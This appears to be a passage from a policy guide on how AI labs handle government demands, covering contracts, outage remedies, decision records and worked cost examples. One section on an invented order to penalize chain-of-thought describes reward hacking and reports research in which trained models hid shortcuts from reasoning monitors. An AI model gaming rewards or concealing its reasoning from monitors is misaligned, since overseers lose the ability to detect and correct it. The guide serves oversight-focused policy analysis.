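The board should first decide who may answer for the company. Under the guidelines, a sufficiently senior manager signs off on replies to governments, staff document them, and the board receives regular reports. A frontier lab could assign authority according to how hard a decision is to undo. An on-call executive might be allowed to pause a model for three days without asking anyone. The board should have to vote before the company gives up a use restriction or disobeys a binding order, since employees could go to prison for disobeying. The rule should name deputies and exclude any director with a stake in the dispute, such as one whose own company reported the flaw.

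A contract with a government customer should set out how the agency requests a new use, how long the lab has to test it, and how the two sides end the contract if they cannot agree. These terms can't stop officials from using other powers, but they save both sides from having to negotiate an exit under an ultimatum.

Commercial contracts need terms for shutdowns that a government forces. Most contracts give customers a credit for short outages and let them terminate after very long ones. Spencer Fane pointed out to companies' lawyers that the 18 days Fable 5 was offline were too long for the first remedy and too short for the second. The firm suggested separate rules for forced shutdowns, with remedies that grow as the shutdown continues, from notice and reduced fees to help with moving to another model and finally a right to leave. It also suggested that suppliers promise to tell customers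 about any threatened export order. A lab should make that promise only with an exception for orders it must keep secret.

The lab also needs a way to cut off one group of users without cutting off everybody. Login checks are not enough, because many requests come from other companies' software. Some of that software switches to the newest model automatically, as Greenberg Traurig warned. The lab could approve whole organizations and make each responsible for its own staff. If the lab must check citizenship itself, it should keep only the result, since investigators can demand any passport scans it stores.

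Test results help in a dispute only if someone outside the lab can repeat them. For each important safety test, the lab should save the exact prompts, model version, settings and number of attempts, and run the same test on rival models. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models only after Amazon's report. A lab that already has those comparisons can answer a similar warning on the first call.

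Having contacts in government is not enough to prevent a crisis. By June 12 Anthropic had been working for weeks with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and two White House offices, yet the warning about Fable 5 still reached officials through Amazon's chief executive. The lab and the government should agree in advance on whom to tell about a serious flaw, how many hours the lab has to reproduce it, and what the lab will switch off in the meantime. Anthropic took some of these steps afterward. It began setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of jailbreaks, and invited outside researchers to submit them through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws.

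Finally, the lab should rehearse its response to government demands. *Rights-Respecting Responses to Government Demands*, a Global Network Initiative exercise for managers, describes an official of a fictional country who phones a social media company's local office. He wants it to delete posts about a protest and identify the user behind three of them. When an employee asks for a written request, he says there is no time. The players must decide whom to consult and on what grounds to answer. The country's laws make the company's local compliance officer personally liable, which puts that officer under the most pressure and may leave them the least free to judge the demand. A lab could run the same exercise with an official who calls on a Friday afternoon about a jailbreak.

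### The first hours

The lab should ask for the demand and its legal basis in writing. If the official will only speak by phone, the lab should send him a written summary of what he asked for and ask him to correct any errors. It should also log each step it takes and when, because it may later have to prove that it obeyed promptly.

Members of the initiative interpret demands narrowly. A lab told to block one model should leave the others running, and a lab told to preserve a user's records should not hand them over. But if a lab risks criminal penalties, it should write to officials with its narrower interpretation and follow the stricter one until they reply.

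People who did not build the model should then test the objection. OpenAI did this when it investigated whether a training mistake had damaged some of its models. It gave an early draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an outside safety group, which responded with *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewers could not judge some important claims because the draft left out basic facts, and OpenAI added most of what they asked for. They mostly agreed with the result, but said it would not persuade a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively, because the company kept some facts private, including how much training it had done.

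Officials in a dispute with a lab are likely to be that suspicious reader. A lab should therefore decide early which commercial secrets it would show to a cleared government tester. It should also sign a confidentiality agreement with an outside firm before it needs a review, because a review like Redwood's takes time to arrange. The outside auditors that the White House wants labs to hire could also do this work.

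While the testing goes on, executives should ask whether obeying or delaying could do harm that they cannot undo. If a flaw might let attackers into hospitals tonight, and a pause would cost only money, the lab should pause the model and argue afterward. If investigators want conversations whose privacy can't be restored after disclosure, the lab should preserve them and ask a judge to rule before handing them over. When both obeying and delaying could do lasting harm, the lab should look for a smaller step. For example, if taking a security model offline might leave a power company exposed but leaving it online might help an attacker, the lab could keep it available only to defenders it has already vetted.

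### Choosing, recording and reviewing

A lab should usually obey a binding order while contesting it, unless obeying would do lasting harm. In that case the lab should seek a stay first. If it fails to get one, it may still be able to withdraw the product lawfully, as Apple did in Britain. A contract term is simpler because the lab can decline it, and mainly has to work out what it would lose by refusing.

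No company can fight every demand in court. The Global Network Initiative suggests choosing cases by the likely benefit to users, the chance of winning, the severity of the demand, the cost, and whether the case is typical or part of a trend. A trend could justify suing over a small order that officials seem likely to repeat. It also makes suing with a weak case riskier, because a defeat would help officials against every other lab.

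Whether it complies or resists, the lab should write a short record of its decision the same day. The record should set out the facts executives relied on, who disagreed, and the legal grounds in a form a court will later consider. It should also state what result would make the lab drop its objection. For example, a lab that thinks a jailbreak is harmless could promise to withdraw the model if government testers use the jailbreak to carry out an attack that isn't possible with any other available model. Officials can then test the lab's claim, and the lab will find it harder to invent new objections if it is proved wrong.

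The record should end with a date for review, perhaps a week away for an offline model and a month away for a contract dispute. The review must come before any legal deadline for appeal. Somebody other than the executive who made the decision should lead the review, because people tend to defend their own choices.

### Invented example: a withdrawal order

Suppose a government orders a lab to take its best model offline. Every day offline costs the lab $20 million. The lab expects negotiations to end the order after 20 days, at a cost of $400 million. If it sues, a judge may grant a stay on day 7, which would limit the loss to $140 million. If the judge refuses, the order lasts until day 30 and costs $600 million.

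Let *p* be the chance of a stay. The average cost of suing, in millions of dollars, is

140*p* + 600(1 − *p*) = 600 − 460*p*.

This is less than 400 when *p* is greater than 200/460, or about 43%.

| Chance of a stay | Average days offline | Average cost of suing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.4 | $508 million | Negotiate |
| 43.5% | 20 | $400 million | Equal |
| 60% | 16.2 | $324 million | Sue |
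| 80% | 11.6 | $232 million | Sue |

The threshold depends only on the three lengths of time, so it would still be 43% for a lab losing $1 million a day. Executives should therefore spend less effort estimating lost revenue and more estimating how long each route will take.

Small changes in those estimates can change which option is cheaper. Anthropic got its first injunction in California 17 days after it sued. If a stay took that long here, the lab would need a 77% chance of getting one for suing to be cheaper than negotiating. The California judge also delayed her injunction by a week. If a stay took effect on day 24, suing would cost more than 20 days of talks even if the stay were certain. But if there were a one-in-four chance that talks would collapse and leave the order in place until day 50, negotiating would cost $550 million on average, and suing would be cheaper even with an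 11% chance of a stay.

The calculation also treats suing and negotiating as alternatives, though a lab can do both. If a lawsuit had no effect on the talks, filing one would always help, since the lab would be back online on day 7 or day 20. But the suit could slow the talks. With a 30% chance of a stay, filing would be worthwhile if it added less than about five and a half days to them.

The calculation leaves out other things entirely. The government may be right about the danger, in which case a quick stay would put a harmful model back online. Customers suffer losses that do not appear in the lab's accounts, and some will leave for good if the shutdown lasts long enough. A settlement may include promises that bind the lab for years. A lab that would go bankrupt after losing $600 million should also weigh the worst case more heavily relative to the average outcome.

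### Invented example: an unreliable use

Suppose a pensions agency decides 500,000 disability claims a year and wants a model to decide them without human review. In tests on old claims, the model gets 4% wrong, which would mean 20,000 wrong decisions a year. The agency's staff get 3% wrong, or 15,000. If the agency would otherwise keep using its staff, the lab would prevent 5,000 errors a year by refusing, not 20,000. If the agency would instead buy a rival's model that gets 6% wrong, refusing would lead to 30,000 errors a year rather than 20,000.

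A supervised trial is a third choice. The model recommends a decision on 10,000 claims, a member of staff makes the final decision on each, and staff handle the other 490,000 as before. The model will get about 400 of the 10,000 wrong, and the result depends on how many of those mistakes the staff catch.

| Reply | Wrong decisions in a year |
|---|---|
| Refuse, and the agency keeps using its staff | 15,000 |
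| Refuse, and the agency buys the rival model | 30,000 |
| Accept | 20,000 |
| Trial, staff catch 75% of the model's errors | 14,800 |
| Trial, staff catch 20% of the model's errors | 15,020 |

For simplicity, the table assumes that staff never overrule the model when it is right. In the trial, they must catch at least a quarter of its errors to do better than they would alone. They may catch fewer if they get used to clicking "approve". If they catch 75%, the same arrangement across all 500,000 claims would leave 5,000 errors a year, a third of the present number.

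The lab should therefore offer the trial and make it large enough to learn from. With 10,000 claims, the lab can measure the model's error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, but with 500 the margin would be about 1.7 points, too wide to tell a 4% error rate from a 3% one. The agreement should set the error rate that would justify expansion, the date the trial ends, and how the agency will report mistakes, since the lab may not be able to see them. It should also require separate error counts for different kinds of claim, because a model that does well on average may do badly on rare illnesses. If the agency refuses to count errors, the lab has a strong reason to refuse this use of the model.

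A wrongly rejected claimant can appeal and receive back payments, although some will suffer badly while they wait. The same calculation would lead to a different answer if the model chose military targets, because a 4% error rate over 500 strikes means 20 wrong targets, and nobody can reverse those strikes on appeal. A lab could still use recorded missions, where a mistake kills no one, to measure how often officers catch the model's errors, but it should not use live strikes for this.

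### Invented example: an order to penalize bad reasoning

Suppose a regulator worries that AI models cheat in training, and orders every lab to penalize any sign of cheating in a model's written reasoning. The order might make cheating harder to catch.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Other AI systems can read it and warn people when a model plans something it shouldn't. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task, such as code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. If the grader deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning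 it, and training may favor the second if the shortcut still earns a reward.

Google saw something like this by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

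If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. An inspector who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty led the model to mention shortcuts less often.

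A lab that cited only this evidence against the order would omit a result that weakens its case. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no clear loss in how well monitors could read that reasoning. It still avoids the practice because it expects that enough of this pressure would make reasoning harder to monitor. Redwood Research thought OpenAI's evidence removed most of the concern, but noted that OpenAI's tests could miss a rare and important change, such as a model no longer mentioning a dangerous goal. The accidental grading affected only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, whereas the regulator's order would apply the penalty throughout training and aim it directly at talk of cheating. Google's run is therefore the closer comparison, though it was small.

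The lab should send the regulator both results before the regulator finds the second one. It should also admit any accidents it has had. Redwood reports that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of three models to graders in 8% of training episodes, and a regulator could fairly ask why labs that make such mistakes should be trusted with an exemption.

The lab should next check the order's wording. If "penalize" could mean stopping an agent when a monitor sees it planning to cheat, the lab can comply without changing how it trains its models, and should ask the regulator to confirm that reading. If the order plainly requires a penalty in training, the lab should agree with the regulator's goal and dispute only the method. It can propose an experiment in which two copies of a small model get the same training, except that one is penalized for what it writes. Testers would then look for cheating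 in the finished work, where they could find it even if the model had not written about it. Before the experiment starts, both sides should agree on what result would show that the order works.

A neutral tester should run the test. Britain's AI Security Institute already examines models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. An American regulator might prefer CAISI.

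The lab should also offer an alternative to the penalty. It can punish cheating that graders find in the finished work and use the reasoning only to raise alarms. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) also suggest adding a final stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. No monitor scores the reasoning in this stage, so the model has none to fool. The method improved monitoring in all three models they had deliberately made harder to read, including one trained against a monitor. But those models were test cases, so the lab should present the method as promising, not as a proven replacement.

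A waiver, which exempts a company from part of a rule, makes sense here because obeying could do damage that is hard to repair. A lab can remove the penalty later, but the model may already have learned to hide its shortcuts, and later models trained on its output may learn to do the same. The lab should therefore apply before its next large training run. It should ask for a waiver that covers only named training runs for perhaps six months, and promise to share its monitoring results. If the regulator has not answered by the run's start date, the lab can postpone the run, which costs money but breaks no rule. If the regulator refuses, the lab can seek a stay. If it must still obey, it should save a copy of the model from before the penalty, so that it can go back to that copy if the order changes.

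Earlier research supports the application. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called the ability to monitor reasoning fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) cites Baker and colleagues' finding that monitors can become much less effective once their feedback influences training.

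The regulator can reasonably reply that this kind of monitoring may not last anyway. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. This is a reason to put an end date on the waiver and to test again before renewing it. But monitors still catch misbehavior by reading the reasoning, so a later decline is a poor argument for damaging it now.

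A lab should not ask for a waiver just because an order is expensive or annoying. Regulators will take the next technical objection less seriously if the last one turned out to be about money.

### Signs that a reply is going wrong

| Reply | How it fails | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| Protest while complying | The protest is only publicity | Reporters receive the objection before the agency does, and it asks for nothing that an official could grant |
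| Comply | The lab does more than the order requires | Staff can't point to the words that require a step, or restrictions spread to other models and countries |
| Refuse | The lab cannot keep refusing | The board has no budget for a long dispute, and executives disagree about which limit matters |
| Sue | The lawsuit ends useful talks | Engineers stop meeting their government counterparts, and lawyers must approve every technical message |

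Executives can tell whether a protest is only publicity by asking what the official would need to sign or change if he agreed tomorrow. If nobody at the lab knows, the protest has no purpose except to look good. The lab should assign someone to send the evidence, answer questions and report back at the review.

Going beyond an order is harder to notice, because each extra step looks cautious. A lab with working access controls would have no excuse for blocking everybody, as Anthropic did in June. Extra restrictions also tend to stay after an order ends. If a lab makes a filter stricter to satisfy officials, it should count the harmless requests it blocks and set a date to loosen the filter. Companies can also overcomply by making promises, so members of the Global Network Initiative commit not to sign voluntary agreements that limit users' privacy or expression in ways the group's principles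 forbid.

Before it refuses, a lab should plan for the government's worst lawful response and for some unlawful ones, since Anthropic faced potential losses far larger than the contract in its dispute with the Pentagon. The board should know how many months the company could last and which customers would leave first. It should also ask employees and major investors privately whether they would support the refusal for that long. If they would not, the lab is better off negotiating an orderly exit now, because refusing publicly and giving in a month later would show officials how much pressure is enough.

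A lab can keep cooperating with the government while suing it. Anthropic discussed Mythos with White House officials in April while it was suing the Pentagon. Before it files, a lab should tell its technical contacts in the government that the suit is coming and propose that they keep meeting. Federal evidence rules generally prevent either side from using what was said in settlement talks to prove or disprove the disputed claim. In criminal cases, however, prosecutors may use statements a company made while negotiating with a regulator. If the order carries criminal penalties, as export controls do, engineers should bring a lawyer to the technical meetings and discuss only test results.
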